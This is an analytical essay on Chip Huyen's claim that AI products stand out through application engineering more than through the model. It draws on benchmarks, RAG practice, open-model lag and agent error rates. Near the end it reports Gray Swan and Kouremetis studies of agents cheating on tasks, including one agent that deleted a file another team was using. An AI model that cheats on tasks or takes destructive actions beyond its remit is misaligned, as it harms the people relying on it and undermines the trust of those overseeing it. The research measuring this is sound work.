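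Gains from post-training may also have a limit. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimates that the length of tasks models can handle is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It now doubles in less than four months, compared with seven and a half before. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of labs' computing budgets. A lab that spends 1% of its budget on reinforcement learning can easily increase that tenfold, but one that already spends half can at most double it without a bigger budget. If this is right, the kind of improvement Huyen was counting on will eventually slow too, although METR's findings at Anthropic show no sign of it yet.

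Most of the information that would settle the question is private. Frontier labs generally don't publish test scores for their base models or say how they divide compute between pre-training, post-training and test time. METR saw more than most outsiders, and Lorica reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. It's still unclear whether better methods improved pre-training, post-training or both. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

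Huyen's forecast about base models is plausible, but nobody outside the labs can confirm it. A proper test would involve giving several generations of base models the same post-training and the same amount of computation per answer, then comparing the results. Only the labs that own the most capable models could run this test on them.

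## Similar models and the value of engineering around them

In October 2025, Huyen expected much of the coming improvement to happen where companies build applications. She had already argued in the first chapter of the O'Reilly book that teams must differentiate through application development, by which she means testing whether the product works, giving the model good instructions and information, and designing the interface. She writes that companies used to train their own models, so a better model gave them a better product, but now many teams use the same model. In January 2025, she wrote in *Common pitfalls when building generative AI applications* that everyone uses the same models, so "the differentiation is product."

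In the book, Huyen also mentions a stronger view, which she attributes to "many people," that models have become commodities. On this view, competing models are similar enough to swap for one another, so owning or choosing one gives little advantage, and data will be the main differentiator.

Huyen's own argument depends on companies having equal access to models, not on the models being alike. If one model were far better than the rest but every company could rent it at the same price, it would give none of them an edge. The argument would fail if a lab kept its best model for its own products. Huyen also gives a reason to doubt that models are fully interchangeable. Providers are converging on the same way of connecting to their models, which makes switching easier, but every model has quirks, and developers who switch have to adjust their prompts, data and workflows.

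### Technology, data and distribution

Huyen lists three competitive advantages in AI: technology, data, and distribution (the ability to put a product in front of users). With shared models, most companies' core technology will be similar, which weakens the first advantage. She thinks distribution probably favors big companies. A partner at a venture capital firm told her that many startups' entire products could be features of Google Docs or Microsoft Office. Huyen asks what would stop Google or Microsoft from having three engineers copy such a product in two weeks if it became popular.

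She finds it harder to say who has the advantage in data. Big companies start with more of it, but a startup that reaches the market first can learn from its users and keep improving. Even if it can't train a model on their data, it can see how they use the product and where the product fails. Almost every AI startup she talked to while writing the book mentioned this "data flywheel." But starting one requires users, so a company with strong distribution can often do it faster.

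Huyen's encouraging examples include Calendly, which could have been a feature of Google Calendar, and Mailchimp, which could have been a feature of Gmail. These examples show that big companies sometimes overlook a good product, but she picked startups that survived, so we can't infer from them how often startups do.

Huyen's list of advantages doesn't include application development, except perhaps as a kind of technology. Application development can make a product better than its rivals today, but a company also needs something rivals can't easily copy. Many of the companies that follow her advice could fail even if she is right about what sets products apart.

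### Evidence from products

Much of Huyen's evidence comes from what companies have said about their own products. LinkedIn took one month to reach 80% of the experience it wanted from an AI product, then four more months to pass 95%. A startup that makes AI sales assistants for online shops told her that getting from 80% to 90% took as long as getting from zero to 80%. Its agents confused similar tools and had trouble sounding like, say, a luxury brand's concierge. More planning and self-correction made them slower.

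These accounts show how much work remains once a company has a good model. They don't show that the work matters more than the model, because neither company repeated the work with a stronger model. Perfecting a product may not always be worthwhile. Huyen said on Lenny's Podcast that some executives would rather have two engineers build a new feature than raise an existing one from 80% to perhaps 85%, and that she has seen companies win with products that were merely good enough.

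Intuit's tax chatbot is a better example because the company changed the interface. Users were lukewarm at first. Intuit found that they hated typing and didn't know what to ask when faced with an empty chat box. It added a few suggested questions to click on, and the feedback became much more positive. Huyen gives no figures for this account, which she heard from Nhung Ho, Intuit's vice president of AI and a fellow panelist at a conference.

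LinkedIn had a similar experience with a chatbot that assessed whether people suited a job. The chatbot could be correct in answering "You're a terrible fit", but users wanted to know what they lacked and how to fix it. Huyen says many teams give up on generative AI because users hated their product, while other teams succeed with similar products. She could look into only two such cases and found that the product was at fault in both.

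She also discussed retrieval-augmented generation on Lenny's Podcast. In this technique, software finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. At many companies she has seen, the biggest improvements came from preparing the documents better, not from choosing a better database. Developers divide documents into chunks. If there is room for 1,000 words, one long chunk can fill it, while very short chunks may each contain too little to be useful. Chunks can also lose their context. If a report names a company only in its opening line, a search for that name may miss the later chunks. Developers can add a summary to each chunk, or a list of questions it answers. Someone told Huyen that rewriting material as questions and answers had brought a very big improvement. These claims are plausible, but she gave no measurements.

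In December 2023, Google said its new model, Gemini, beat ChatGPT on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Google had used a prompting technique called CoT@32, which by Huyen's account meant showing Gemini 32 examples while ChatGPT got only five. For this example, her chapter does include scores for both models with both methods.

| Model | Five examples | CoT@32 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.04% | 6.34 points |
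| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.29% | 0.89 points |

GPT-4 led Gemini by 2.7 points when prompted with five examples, but Gemini led by 2.75 points with CoT@32. The prompting method therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between these two models. GPT-4 gained less than a point from CoT@32, so developers can't assume that a technique that works well on one model will work as well on another.

Giving a model tools can also improve its results. In her January 2025 post on agents, Huyen cites Chameleon, a 2023 system that equipped GPT-4 with 13 tools, including Bing search and a program that describes images. Chameleon outperformed GPT-4 alone on several benchmarks. The model was the same in both cases, so the comparison is a fair test of the surrounding software.

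Poor engineering can also waste a good model. Huyen told SuperDataScience in 2026 that her research tool kept focusing on companies' New York offices. She traced this to one example in her prompt, and removing it made the tool work much better. Some of her agents also made about 1,000 web page visits for one request, at a cost of a dollar or two, but visited only 20 distinct pages.

### When the model matters more

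Huyen concedes that a stronger model can make a product obsolete. Suppose a company sells a tool for reading PDF files because ChatGPT reads them badly. Once ChatGPT improves, customers have much less reason to buy the tool. She says it might survive if it used open models and served customers who want to run everything themselves. The workarounds that developers build for weak models also become unnecessary as models improve, so some of the engineering she recommends is useful only for a short time.

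Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, depend heavily on the model. Huyen says they typically need stronger models than other applications do, partly because their mistakes can do more damage and partly because errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *p*ⁿ. Her example is a model that is right 95% of the time:

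- 10 steps: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%
- 100 steps: 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. But in the same post, Huyen recommends having agents check their plans before acting, check the results afterward and correct their mistakes. Suppose these checks catch and repair 80% of errors. The error rate per step then falls from 5% to 1%, as it would with a model that is right 99% of the time:

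- 10 steps: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%
- 100 steps: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Good engineering can partly make up for a weaker model, but this gets much harder on long tasks. To complete 100 steps 90% of the time, an agent needs about 99.9% accuracy per step. A model with 95% accuracy per step would need checks that repair 98% of its errors to reach that level.

Errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a model may handle some tasks easily and fail at others. In the extreme case, where it gets either every step of a task right or every step wrong, a model with 95% accuracy would complete 95% of tasks, however long they were. Clustered errors make models more likely to complete long tasks than Huyen's figures suggest, but they also make self-correction less reliable, because a model that misunderstood a task while doing it may well misunderstand it again while checking.

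### How interchangeable the models are

One way to judge commoditization is to compare the best closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

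Other estimates are similar or somewhat larger. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Public tests may therefore make open models look better than they are, perhaps because some developers train models for those tests.

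How much a lag of several months matters depends on the task. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), either kind of model will do for tasks that take a person less than about eight hours. Mozilla promotes open-source AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Kimi K3.1 Pro also costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). For companies whose tasks are well within both models' abilities, then, the two are close to commodities.

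Companies attempting harder tasks have more reason to pay for the best model. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the labs had models their customers couldn't use, which is a bigger problem for Huyen's argument than the gap between publicly available models.

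Models also differ in ways that ability scores don't measure. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

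| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. A company that switches to a cheaper model with similar scores could therefore end up with a much less trustworthy product. Huyen once shared a table of things people wrongly think will improve their AI applications, including constantly evaluating which model is smarter. Her advice may be sound for small differences in intelligence, but Gray Swan's results are a good reason to compare how models behave.

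Developers can reduce the problem without changing models. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same cybersecurity tasks with three different sets of instructions. Strict orders not to cheat cut the cheating rate by about three quarters, from 33.0% to 8.5%, though eight models still cheated and the orders made four of them cheat more in some cases. The drop strongly supports Huyen's side, but the models still weren't equally trustworthy. Developers can also change other parts of the software around a model, such as by limiting an agent's permissions or having another program check its work, but the experiment didn't test how much those measures would add.

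### The falling cost of software

AI has also made the software around a model easier to copy. In early 2026, Huyen published a small tool that searches GitHub every day for projects that might interest her, then sorts and ranks them. She recalled that it got about 300,000 views in a week, and that the day after she posted it, someone emailed to say they loved it and had used AI to make an exact copy. She told SuperDataScience that this made her realize people can copy any existing software, though she added that nobody was going to rebuild Google Search in a weekend.

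Her tool was probably much easier to copy than most commercial products because it was small and easy to describe. Still, the story shows a weakness in her argument. If rivals can rent the same model and quickly reproduce the software around it, application development gives a company only a brief lead. Huyen said the cost of building software was approaching zero but its value was not. Software that costs little to build can solve an expensive problem, but if competitors can copy it in a day, they will push down the price, and most of the benefit will go to customers.

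Knowing what to build may stay scarce for longer. In October 2025, Huyen described an "idea crisis," in which people had tools that could design and code almost anything but didn't know what to make. Some problems also need a human solution rather than software. Huyen thought this was the case when a founder pitched her a platform for coordinating agents to fix poor communication between product and engineering teams.

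Skilled engineers may also get more out of the same tools. Huyen told Lenny's Podcast about a trial at a friend's company, where a manager sorted 30 to 40 engineers into three groups by performance. He gave a random half of each group an AI coding tool, which she thought was Cursor. The manager thought the best engineers gained the most. This is weak evidence, since each half-group had only about six people and he judged the results himself. Another company told her that its senior engineers were the most resistant to AI tools.

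AI may not have made finished products as easy to produce as code. When Huyen asked companies whether AI coding tools made them more productive, they often said they felt more productive or pointed to the extra code they were producing. She told Lenny's Podcast that the number of lines is a poor measure of productivity. Some of the extra code may be useless or still waiting for people to review and test it. LinkedIn's experience also suggests that a promising early version is far from a finished product.

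If AI leads companies to release many more products, those products will have to compete harder for users' attention. That would make distribution more valuable, and Huyen expected big companies to have the advantage there.
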